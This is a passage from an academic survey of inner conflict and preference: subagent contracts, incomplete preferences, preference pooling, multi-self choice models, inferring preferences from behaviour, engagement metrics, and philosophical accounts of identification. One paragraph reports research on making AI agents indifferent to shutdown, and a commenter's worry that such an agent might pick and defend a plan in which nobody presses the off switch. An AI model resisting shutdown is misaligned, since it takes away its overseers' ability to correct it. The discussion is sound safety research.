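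To see what this costs them, suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and will get one offer. If they have mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni. Their average utilities depend on which swaps they allow:

| Plan | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Veto both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Allow both | 2.5 | 2 |
| Allow only mushroom to anchovy | 3 | 1 |
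| Allow only anchovy to pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If they sign a contract in advance to allow both, each gains 0.5. They end up with anchovy as often as before, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. The contract also completes the committee's ranking, which is now sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. A weighted sum of their utilities gives the same ranking for any weight on David between one third and two thirds.

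The contract needs adjusting if the offers are uneven. If they start with mushroom only a quarter of the time, allowing both swaps would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would lose his anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw before the pizza arrives, which makes David give up his veto with probability one third. They then get anchovy as often as without the contract, and both gain 0.25 on average.

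Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and ranks neither against some third option. The student's preferences have this structure, as does any gap that survives a small improvement. They also argue that a system without this structure already has a utility function. They conclude that gaps are unstable, because an agent can do better by filling them in.

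Wentworth and Lorell offer this as a sketch, not a rigorous proof, and list several of its assumptions. The members must agree about which offers are likely, and their bargaining must not break down. Oddly, they must also look ahead when they sign the contract but judge each swap as if it were the last. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this could describe an agent whose preferences were set in advance by someone else or by evolution.

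### Planning with gaps

Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the losses come from the veto rule, not from the gaps. An agent that looks ahead can follow what he calls the Caprice Rule, which excludes any course of action dominated by another available one. If the agent can see that swapping mushroom for anchovy will let it swap anchovy for pepperoni, it won't stay with mushroom. If it can't see this, it won't know it has missed anything, so it will have no reason to change its preferences.

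Wentworth objected that even an agent that thinks about the future seldom knows which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can treat this uncertainty as part of the option. Suppose an agent that accepts anchovy has an even chance of then being offered pepperoni, which it would take with probability p. Accepting anchovy is then a lottery that ends in pepperoni with probability 0.5p and in anchovy otherwise. The agent can compare this lottery with mushroom, and if it has no preference between them, it can choose either without pursuing a dominated strategy.

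Wentworth also suspected that the rule fills in the gaps anyway, one decision at a time. Thornley conceded that this could happen once the agent had faced a wide enough range of choices. He also conceded that an agent with a gap between A and B may have no reason to preserve it. If the agent came to prefer A to B, it would choose A, and it doesn't currently object to choosing A.

Sami Petersen formalized the idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent first rules out every plan it considers worse than another available plan. If several plans remain, it avoids any that was worse than an alternative at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The agent's preferences don't need to be transitive, but they can't contain a cycle with a strict preference, a condition that excludes May's students.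 They must also stay the same over time, and the agent must know the structure of the decisions ahead, though not how chance events will turn out. If the probability of an event can depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, the agent must also work backwards from its later choices.

This shows that gaps in an agent's preferences needn't leave it worse off. Petersen also asks whether these gaps persist in the agent's behaviour, which he calls the problem of trammelling. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay all along, because it could equally have set off towards the water. He also proves that some choices always remain arbitrary for agents that discover new options along the way. If the options fall into groups, with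 everything comparable inside a group and nothing comparable across groups, at least one option from each group remains a possible choice.

A commenter objected that this puts all the trammelling at the start. Once the agent picks a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. The pizza committee illustrates this objection. Petersen's rule excludes vetoing both swaps, since allowing both is better for David and for John, but it permits the other three plans. Each of those is also the best plan for some fixed weighting: allowing both if David's weight is between one third and two thirds, allowing only the swap to anchovy if his weight is higher, and allowing only the swap to pepperoni if it is lower. An observer who saw only what the committee did could not tell whether it had fixed weights or had picked one of the three plans at random, unless it faced the same situation afresh and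 chose another plan.

Thornley wants to use gaps in preference to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines preferring one thing to another as reliably choosing the first over the second. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) describes the resulting proposal to train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would have no preference about when people switch it off, and so no reason to resist. The commenter worried that it might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, and then defend that plan.

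### When every part gains

In the pizza example, the contract is attractive because both members do better with it. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when subagents can combine so that all of them gain. They describe each subagent by a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what it expects and what it favours. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because training a neural network usually means raising the log-probability it assigns to the data.

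They consider two ways of combining the distributions P₁, …, Pₙ with weights β that add up to one:

- A linear pool takes the weighted average of the probabilities, P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o).
- A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The logarithmic pool is closely related to Harsanyi's theorem because it adds the subagents' log utilities with fixed weights and turns the total back into probabilities. A subagent gains if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

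Suppose Omar has two motives that both strongly favour lamb but differ about the alternatives:

| | Lamb | Fish | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First motive | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Second motive | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 95.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Each motive's expected utility is −0.254 under its own distribution. The linear pool lowers it to −0.286 for both motives, while the logarithmic pool raises it to −0.232. The logarithmic pool multiplies the motives' probabilities, so any dish that either motive dislikes gets less probability, which leaves more for the dish they agree on.

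Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off. They compare linear pooling to picking a dictator at random, which is bad for everyone who disagrees with the dictator. A logarithmic pool can't do it either if there are only two outcomes. Suppose one subagent gives lamb a higher probability than the other does. The pooled probability lies between theirs, so it is lower than the first's and higher than the second's. The first can gain from this only if it favours the alternative, and the second only if it favours lamb, which contradicts the assumption that the first gives lamb the higher probability. With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can make every subagent better off for some distributions, but for some groups no choice of weights works.

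Lee and colleagues show that a subagent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. They also prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of different subagents. Finding such a split for Omar would therefore not be evidence that he has those motives.

The results depend heavily on the measure of utility. If Omar ate lamb every night, his first motive's utility would rise further, to −0.062. So by this measure, a subagent acting alone doesn't maximize its utility, and it gains from the pool because the pool makes lamb more likely. This is a strange way to describe a motive, which we normally expect to aim at whatever it values most. It makes more sense for a language model, which produces words in proportion to their probabilities.

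Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper, has a broader project he calls coalitional agency. In informal essays, he treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that keep their own goals, and he doubts that a theory of such agents should start from a single weighted sum. One of his concerns is that members can gain by exaggerating their preferences. If David and John have equal weights and are choosing between pepperoni and anchovy, pepperoni wins by 2.5 to 2. If David claims that anchovy is worth 4.5 to him instead of 3, anchovy wins by 2.75 to 2.5. Ngo is interested in procedures that would remove this incentive, though so far this is a research programme and not a worked-out theory.

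It isn't obvious that the problem carries over to a person, whose motives don't submit claims. The closest parallel may be a craving much stronger than the pleasure it leads to, as in addicts who want a drug they no longer like. If options are scored by strength of craving, the cigarette scores too high, as anchovy does when David exaggerates. But this can happen without any part of Ruth lying, so a procedure that rewards honesty wouldn't correct it.

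## Can inner conflict be inferred from behaviour?

Suppose a researcher can see everything Ruth buys and smokes but can't ask her anything. Her smoking in the evenings is consistent with a single ranking that puts smoking on top, but also with a craving that overrides her judgement. The researcher needs a model with more than one ranking to consider the second explanation. But the more rankings a model allows, the more patterns of behaviour it fits, and if it fits every pattern, none of them can be evidence of conflict under that model.

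### How many rankings can explain anything?

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, imagined a researcher who knows what a person chooses from every possible menu but nothing about the circumstances. The researcher would first look for a single ranking under which the person always chooses the highest-ranked item available. If there isn't one, the researcher can look for several rankings and count a choice as explained if any of them ranks it first on the menu.

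No single ranking fits the dieter who found large temptations disproportionately hard to resist. She chose as follows:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| None or small | None |
| Small or large | Small |
| None or large | Large |
| All three | Small |

Two rankings are enough to explain her four choices. The ranking small ≻ none ≻ large explains the two times she took the small dessert, and large ≻ none ≻ small explains the other two choices.

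The same method works for any pattern of choices. It starts with an option that she doesn't choose from the full menu, here no dessert. Each of the other options gets a ranking with that option first and no dessert second. When she takes a dessert, the ranking with that dessert first explains her choice. When she takes no dessert, something must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing item first explains her choice. With n options, n − 1 rankings are therefore enough, and Kalai and colleagues show that some patterns of choice need that many.

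With three options there are 24 possible patterns of choice. Six of them fit a single ranking, and each of the 24 fits some pair of rankings. With four options, 24 of the 20,736 possible patterns fit a single ranking, and every pattern fits some set of three rankings.

Fitting the dieter's choices also doesn't reveal her motives. Four different pairs of rankings fit them, and each pair includes a ranking with the small dessert on top. But in the original example, she judged that having no dessert was best and having the large one was worst, and her temptation ranked the options the other way round. She took the small dessert as a compromise, so the researcher would be wrong about her motives even with a pair that fits her choices.

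Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that even a fully specified theory of how motives combine typically has no testable implications unless it limits the number of selves. In their 2012 version of the paper, the menu can affect how a person's utility functions combine. They measure how irrational her choices are by counting "mistakes", and show that, under an extra assumption about scale, each mistake generally requires at most five "reasons". A theorist who can add selves freely can therefore accommodate each new anomaly.

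Harsanyi's fixed weights avoid this problem, because a weighted sum of any number of utility functions is still one utility function. Models with exactly two selves can also be tested and found wrong. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. Researchers can count the people in a household, but it is much less clear what they would count inside one person.

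### Two models with the same predictions

Two models may be impossible to tell apart from behaviour even when each allows only two motives. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that their model of a diner who always gives in to temptation implies the same behaviour as Strotz's model of changing preferences.

The two models differ on whether she is better off without the burger. In Strotz's model, she is clearly better off only if every self gains. Her lunchtime self loses the meal it wanted, so removing an option can never be a clear improvement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, removing the burger can be a clear improvement because she has a single ranking, in which the smaller menu is higher. An employer deciding whether to take burgers off the canteen menu would reach different conclusions under the two models, and no record of her choices could show which model to use.

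Other models make the same predictions for only some choices. For example, the dual-self and quasi-hyperbolic models' predictions differed only once the task had a four-day deadline, so more varied data would help distinguish them.

### What can spending show about broken plans?

When a dynamically inconsistent person drops a plan, her spending doesn't show that she ever had it. In *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) ask what a researcher can still learn from her purchases.

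Suppose she buys 3 units of a good in one period, 2 in the next and 4 in the last, at prices of 8, 2 and 1. Assume that an extra unit is worth no more to her when she already has more of the good in that period. If she discounts at a constant rate, her purchases put two limits on her discount factor δ:

- She buys more in the first period than in the second, though the price is four times as high. She must be impatient enough for δ to be at most 1/4.
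- She buys more in the third period than in the second, when the price is half as high. She must be patient enough for δ to be at least 1/2.

No δ meets both limits, so she doesn't discount at a constant rate. Her purchases pass a test for present bias that Blow, Browning and Crawford developed in 2021, using equations that hold when a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic consumer is doing as well as she can. But passing isn't evidence of present bias here, because Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that any amounts would pass at prices like these, which fall each period and fall more steeply at first.

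Echenique and Tserenjigmid also show that some spending passes the test even though no version of the quasi-hyperbolic model could produce it. Estimates based on the test can be wrong too. In some cases the model determines δ exactly, for example at 0.9, but the test's equations also allow δ = 1. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that the problem is hard, and they don't have an exact test for a consumer observed only once.

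Several observations of the same person can be more informative. Suppose two cafés always serve pizza and pasta, and each day one of them also has a special. Mia and Ben choose a café and then a meal:

| | Special | Goes to | Eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, Monday | Cake at café B | Café A | Pasta |
| Mia, Tuesday | Cake at café A | Café B | Pasta |
| Ben, Monday | Salad at café B | Café B | Pizza |
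| Ben, Tuesday | Salad at café A | Café A | Pasta |

Mia can't be naive. She preferred her plan for café A on Monday and her plan for café B on Tuesday, but what she planned to eat in each case was available at that café on both days. A naive person with a stable ranking couldn't have both preferences. A sophisticated person could behave like Mia if she expected to eat the cake whenever it was in front of her.

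Ben can't be sophisticated. On Monday he ordered pizza at café B, so he could predict that he would order it there again on Tuesday, when the only change was that the salad was gone. He went to café A for pasta instead. On Monday he could likewise predict that he would order pasta at café A, but he went to café B for pizza. If he had predicted his orders, these choices would contradict each other. But he may be naive, and plan each morning to have the salad.

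So two days of lunches can, in principle, distinguish someone who foresees temptation from someone who doesn't, without anyone asking about their plans. The inference assumes that each person's preferences are the same on both days. If Mia likes to alternate between cafés, her lunches are no evidence of whether cake tempts her. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think their tests suit laboratory experiments better than surveys, because the tests require several choices from each person.

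### Preferences or mistakes?

A machine that learns what people want from what they do must also decide which of their actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. They suppose that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation. Here are four explanations of Ruth's behaviour:

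| Her planner | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Pursues what she wants, except when craving interferes | To abstain |
| Always does what she wants most | To do exactly what she does |
| Always does what she wants least | To do the opposite of what she does |
| Produces the same actions whatever she wants | Nothing |

All four predict the same actions in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish them. Any reward function fits any behaviour, since we can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour.

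The usual remedy in machine learning is to favour simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Any explanation has to generate Ruth's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The last three explanations add only a line or two to that program and are therefore among the simplest possible. The sensible explanation also has to specify when her cravings come and how much they distort her choices, so its program is probably longer.

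This last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. But Armstrong and Mindermann do prove that simplicity can't distinguish the sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which Ruth wants to smoke and her planner works against her wants. A machine that accepted the mirror image would try to help Ruth by buying her cigarettes. Simplicity can't rule it out because reversing both her wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. Boltzmann choice with a negative β was a small example of this.

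The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation takes a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. The theorem covers languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a reward function, take little code. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help identify the right explanation either.

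Some cognitive scientists think that many biases are sensible ways to use limited time and attention. This might supply the missing constraint, because a machine could then assume that people satisfy their own preferences as well as their mental resources allow. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that this approach could in theory explain many biases, but think it extremely difficult in practice. The approach would explain biases as adaptations to an ancestral environment, and so assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Armstrong and Mindermann reject that assumption.

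The constraint would rule out a planner that always does what Ruth wants least. But if she wants to do exactly what she does, her choices are already as good as possible, so the constraint wouldn't obviously rule out that explanation. The constraint also doesn't fit akrasia well, because Ruth has already worked out that she would do better not to smoke, and more time to think wouldn't change her answer.

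People regularly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong, and that people could not have learned these from observing behaviour alone. They think a machine would need some too.

It might also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one example, a poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that *he* has the better cards. If we could see her calculating the odds from her cards, the first explanation would be more plausible. But we would need to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards, which is hard to work out when the thinking happens in a brain.

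### Learning from biased agents

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) starts with the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A program that treats her smoking as random error could predict it well and still be wrong about what she values. The paper therefore lists in advance the ways an agent might fail to get what it wants: having false beliefs, acting partly at random, or discounting the future inconsistently.

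The modelled agents divide the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and delay is in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same two rewards were worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent planned to wait for the $110. Some agents foresee this reversal and others don't.

The agents walk around a grid of streets with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. A naive agent takes the shortest route towards the café, but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated agent takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. The program calculates how likely the observed route would be under many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, then updates the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule.

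One can infer from the naive agent's route that the agent either acts very randomly or is naive. If the agent is naive, it must value the café more than the donut shop, or it wouldn't have set out for the café. But it can't value the café much more, or it would have kept walking. If the noodle shop is closed, the agent may instead have taken the longer route because it was heading there and didn't know about the closure.

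In one test, an agent ate at the donut shop twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The program estimated a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a version without inconsistent discounting inferred that it preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to the program's estimate, but the margin of error also allows for an even split.

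People's explanations of the agent's route depended a lot on background information. After seeing evidence that the agent liked the café, 120 people rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation. Other people, who saw no such evidence and wrote their own explanations, mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or a liking for a particular shop.

The test involved no real person's preferences, so Evans and colleagues could check only whether the program's answers matched human judgements. They call finding a better standard a priority. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to the program, which gives sensible answers partly because its hypotheses don't include an agent that aims for what it wants least.

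Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method that starts with a roughly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent, without listing particular biases. They consider this promising, though starting near rationality is also an assumption about people. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) takes up the related problem of separating a person's goals from her beliefs.

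### Engagement and what users want

Online platforms often treat what people click on or keep watching as what they want to see. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this can harm users even if the platform cares only about their welfare. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish the crisps and refills the bowl, though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

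In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive system and a reflective one. While she is interested, each video gives the reflective system an average value of v. Spending the same time away from the platform would give it W. After each video, she stays interested with probability q. Once she has lost interest, she would like to leave, but with probability p the impulsive system moves on to the next video before she can consider leaving. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

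She is interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and then watches another p/(1 − p) that are worth nothing to her. So if she uses the platform at all,

videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, and at first v is 3, q is 0.9 and p is 0. Three different changes would double the length of her visits:

| | Videos per visit | Utility |
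|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 20 |
| Videos hold her interest for longer (q = 0.95) | 20 | 40 |
| Videos become more moreish (p = 10/11) | 20 | 10 |
| Videos take longer to get to the point (q = 0.95, v = 1.5) | 20 | 10 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell these changes apart. If it can vary only moreishness, it will keep raising p as long as her visits get longer. At p = 20/21, she watches 30 videos and would look to the platform like a very enthusiastic user, but her utility is zero. Any further increase makes visiting worse than staying away, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement in this way always leaves her with zero utility.

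Moreish content isn't always bad for her, since videos that appeal to impulse may also be better. If v rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 1, she is best off when p is about 0.68, with a utility of nearly 25. Engagement is also a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value.

The last two rows of the table have the same engagement and the same utility, but only the moreish videos involve inner conflict. Long-winded videos waste her time without tempting her to stay after she has lost interest. Even a platform that knew she was getting less from longer visits couldn't infer that she was conflicted. It could find out by asking how much she had wanted to watch. With the moreish videos she wanted 10 and watched 20, while with the long-winded ones she wanted all 20.

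Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective system's preferences are the user's real ones. Whether they are is a separate question from what her behaviour shows. When she watches extra videos, she also isn't acting akratically in the way Ruth does with her cigarette, because she moves on to the next video before considering whether to stop.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

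The engagement-based ranking matched what readers said they wanted slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but did worse for political tweets, by 0.18. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking. So for political tweets, at least, what kept people on Twitter differed from what they said they wanted.

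Milli and colleagues then selected, from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, the ten that the person most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter ranked highest, mostly because they included fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's considered answers therefore still reflect some of the biases that ranking by engagement is supposed to exploit.

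The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is unlike scrolling past them. The audit also doesn't show that the participants were conflicted. Someone who replies angrily to a tweet may never have wanted to read it, and the ranking may wrongly count the reply as a sign of interest. Others may have told the researchers what they thought they ought to want. Milli and colleagues didn't ask people whether they had stayed longer than they meant to, which would have given more direct evidence of a conflict.

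## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should count?

Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that a platform user's reflective preferences are her real ones, and Ruth's friends would probably assume the same about her wish to stop smoking. But favouring one ranking over the other requires a reason. Some philosophers look for the preferences that are most truly the person's own, while others ask which it would be rational for her to act on. An economist who sets a tobacco tax, or an engineer who builds an assistant for Ruth, has to decide which preferences to serve even if philosophers never agree.

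### Frankfurt on identification

For Frankfurt, the unwilling addict's desire to abstain is more his own than his craving is, because he wants that desire to move him and so *identifies* with it. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) explained that this is possible because people can step back from what is going on in their minds, approve or disapprove of what they find there, and want to be different.

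This view is attractive in Ruth's case. She didn't choose her craving, and its strength alone seems a poor reason to count it, whereas taking sides against it is something she does herself. The view also explains why hiding cigarettes can be a kindness to a smoker who hates her habit but is interference if she is content with it.

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a second-order desire is only another desire. If Ruth has a craving, a desire to abstain and a wish that the desire to abstain should win, then adding the wish is "just to increase the number of contenders". The wish might come merely from fear of the neighbours. If it needs a third-order desire to back it, that desire needs a fourth-order one, and so on without end. A person could also be a wanton at the second level, having several second-order desires and not caring which prevails.

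Frankfurt tried to stop the regress by saying that a person can commit herself "decisively" to a first-order desire. Watson called this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to consider any higher-order desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later accepted that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

His second attempt compares commitment to checking a sum, an example that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* also discusses. Someone adds up a column of figures, checks the answer and gets the same result. She could go on checking for ever. Stopping out of boredom would be arbitrary, but stopping because she is confident that any further check would agree is not, since her confidence extends to the checks she hasn't made. Similarly, Ruth can stop at her second-order wish if she is confident that more reflection wouldn't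 turn her against it. Frankfurt calls such a person wholehearted. She may still crave cigarettes, but she isn't divided about which of her desires she sides with. He later added that wholeheartedness consists in having no interest in changing her commitment. Because this is not a further attitude towards her desires, it adds nothing that would itself need approval.

This answers the charge that the regress has to end arbitrarily. However, a sum has a right answer, and someone can be confident of a wrong one. Ruth can't settle whether any questions remain about her wish by feeling that none do, since she may simply lack curiosity. Wholeheartedness is therefore better evidence that a desire is hers than that acting on it would be wise.

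The theory also gives little guidance to a person whose higher-order desires conflict. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, imagines someone who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Frankfurt thought that a severe conflict of this kind "destroys him as a person" and leaves him a bystander to his own motives. This seems too strong a claim about most divided loyalties. Sartre's student, torn between his country and his mother, is recognisably a person and still needs to know what to do.

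### Watson on values

Watson thought the important difference was between what a person values and what she merely wants. Her values are her judgements about what is worth doing and what makes a life good. In his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in the act. The urge can be very strong and still not count as a reason when they deliberate about what to do.

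On this account, people usually deliberate about what is worth doing rather than about their desires. Ruth thinks about her lungs and the price of cigarettes, and asks whether smoking is worth it. She concludes that it isn't, so she naturally wants her craving not to make her smoke. This second-order volition seems to have authority because it follows from a judgement that has authority. Watson can therefore explain why Frankfurt's cases are persuasive without giving second-order desires any special status. He also avoids the regress, because doubts about Ruth's judgement are doubts about whether smoking is worth it, and she can answer them without finding a higher desire.

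A person's values and second-order wishes sometimes favour different acts. Nina judges that an evening of craving would be worse than a cigarette, but she wishes she preferred abstaining. If her judgement is what counts, she should smoke tonight.

MIT OpenCourseWare raises two difficulties for Watson's view. First, it is unclear what valuing is if it isn't a kind of desiring. David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it, which would turn Watson's view back into something like Frankfurt's. Second, as Watson himself came to accept, a person may freely do what she doesn't think best because it is "fun, or thrilling". Someone who dances until three before a day at work may think she ought to be in bed and still dance wholeheartedly. It would be strange to say that the dancing wasn't her own act.

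### Bratman on plans

Michael Bratman, who described Sam and his bottle of wine, gives authority to a person's plans, and especially to her policies about which desires to treat as reasons. Ruth might have a policy of giving her craving no weight when she decides what to do after dinner. The policy has authority because of its part in her life over time, so she needn't approve of it from some higher level. Plans connect what she does on Monday with what she does on Friday, and that continuity is part of what makes her one agent instead of a series of momentary ones. A passing wish doesn't provide this continuity, even if it is a wish about her desires. Bratman also requires that the policy not conflict with her other policies of the same kind, a condition that resembles Frankfurt's wholeheartedness.

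Plans are most useful when a person's values don't settle a choice. Suppose Sartre's student, who can't rank his options, joins the Free French and adopts a policy of putting the war first. His mother's welfare matters as much as before, and he hasn't discovered that the war matters more. But he no longer has to give both considerations equal weight each day, and a friend who wants to help him now has some idea how. An account based on plans explains this better than Frankfurt's or Watson's does.

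A policy can also organise a life badly. Someone with an eating disorder may have a firm, long-standing policy of never treating hunger as a reason to eat, and it may shape her life more than any of her other decisions. Bratman's account concerns what it takes for a person to govern herself, so it doesn't imply that her policy is good for her. But her doctor would be wrong to help her follow the policy just because it is hers.

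### Arpaly on Huckleberry Finn

If Huckleberry Finn's own judgement is what counts, he should have turned Jim in. Most readers think he does much better by acting against it.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in work from the early 2000s, argued that this isn't just luck. During his time on the river with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a person with hopes and fears like his own. Huck can't state this as a reason, and by the morality he has learned it isn't one, but it is what moves him. His reluctance therefore responds to something that does count against betraying Jim, and he deserves credit for it. He would deserve much less credit if he had only been too lazy to find the slave-catchers.

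Arpaly makes a similar claim about rationality, that acting against one's own judgement can be more rational than following it. In her example, Emily believes that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, but she becomes restless and sad and eventually leaves, which she sees as weakness. Yet much of what Emily knows about herself counts against a career in chemistry, and her unhappiness is a response to this evidence, though she has never put it together.

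These cases count against any rule that always favours judgement, but they don't support a rule that favours impulse. Whether an impulse should count depends on what it responds to. Nicotine produces Ruth's craving whether or not a cigarette would do her any good. But if her cigarette break were also her only ten minutes alone in an exhausting day, part of her desire to smoke might be a response to a real need that she left out when she judged it best to stop. Neither her stated judgement nor her smoking would reveal that need.

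The difficulty is that Emily can't use the theory as advice. While she is restless, she can't tell whether her restlessness is insight or laziness, and if she could, she would probably revise her judgement and stop being akratic. Arpaly replies that an account of which actions are rational doesn't also have to be a manual for the agent.

### Bruckner on second-order preferences

Donald Bruckner argued in 2011 that second-order preferences neither override first-order preferences nor add weight to them. They bear on an action only insofar as the action changes or preserves a first-order preference. In one of his examples, Kara wants to prefer spending now to saving now, but this second-order preference gives her little reason to spend.

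Nina's desirabilities, from Jeffrey's theory, make the argument more exact. If her second-order preference overrode her taste for cigarettes, she would abstain tonight and get an evening worth 4 instead of 6. But she wished for the evening worth 10, on which she abstains and prefers to abstain. Her wish gives her a reason to change her taste, for instance by having the treatment, but not to act as if she had already changed it.

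Nina's wish could still matter tonight if abstaining could help change her taste. Abstaining would leave her 2 units worse off this evening, but a new taste that she acted on would leave her 4 units better off on each later evening. Counting the next thirty evenings, abstaining tonight is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a lasting change by more than 1 in 60, since 4 × 30 × 1/60 = 2. On Bruckner's view, then, her wish still counts, in the same ranking as everything else she cares about.

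Bruckner distinguishes a second-order preference from a fully reflective judgement about which preference to have. This answers a possible objection that Nina's wish deserves more respect if she has thought hard about it. The two can conflict. A. C. W. Bethel described someone who wants a Porsche and wants not to want one, but who decides on reflection that he ought to get rid of the second desire because it is spoiling his fun. His overall judgement favours the lower-level desire. Because such judgements differ from second-order preferences, Bruckner's argument doesn't affect Ruth's judgement that she would do better not to smoke. It shows only that her wish to be free of the craving has no extra authority over whether she smokes tonight.

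### Counting only choices that never conflict

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whose model of addiction had a "hot mode", proposed in 2009 a way for economists to assess a person's welfare without deciding which of her preferences are real. Their rule counts x as better for her than y only if

she never chooses y in any situation in which x is also available.

A situation includes the menu and anything else that might affect her choice without being part of what she gets, such as the time of day or how someone words the question. If she picks x in some situations and y in others, the rule leaves them unranked. The resulting relation can't be circular. If it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a, she could never choose any of them from a menu of just those three, but she has to choose something.

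Suppose Ruth's options are abstaining, a fresh cigarette and a stale one. In the morning, when she can commit herself for the evening, she acts on a weight of 0.7 for health. After dinner she acts on a weight of 0.3. With the scores used earlier, her two rankings are as follows:

| | Abstain | Fresh cigarette | Stale cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 7 | 3 | 1.2 |
| After dinner | 3 | 7 | 2.8 |

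The smoker never takes a stale cigarette when she could have a fresh one or abstain, so the rule ranks the stale cigarette below both. But it doesn't rank a fresh cigarette against abstaining, which is the comparison that matters most.

Even without the morning choices, it takes very little inconsistency to produce a gap. Suppose a smoker chooses independently each evening, and an economist applies the rule to the evenings observed so far:

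| Chance of smoking each evening | Chance of a gap after 30 evenings | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 97% |
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

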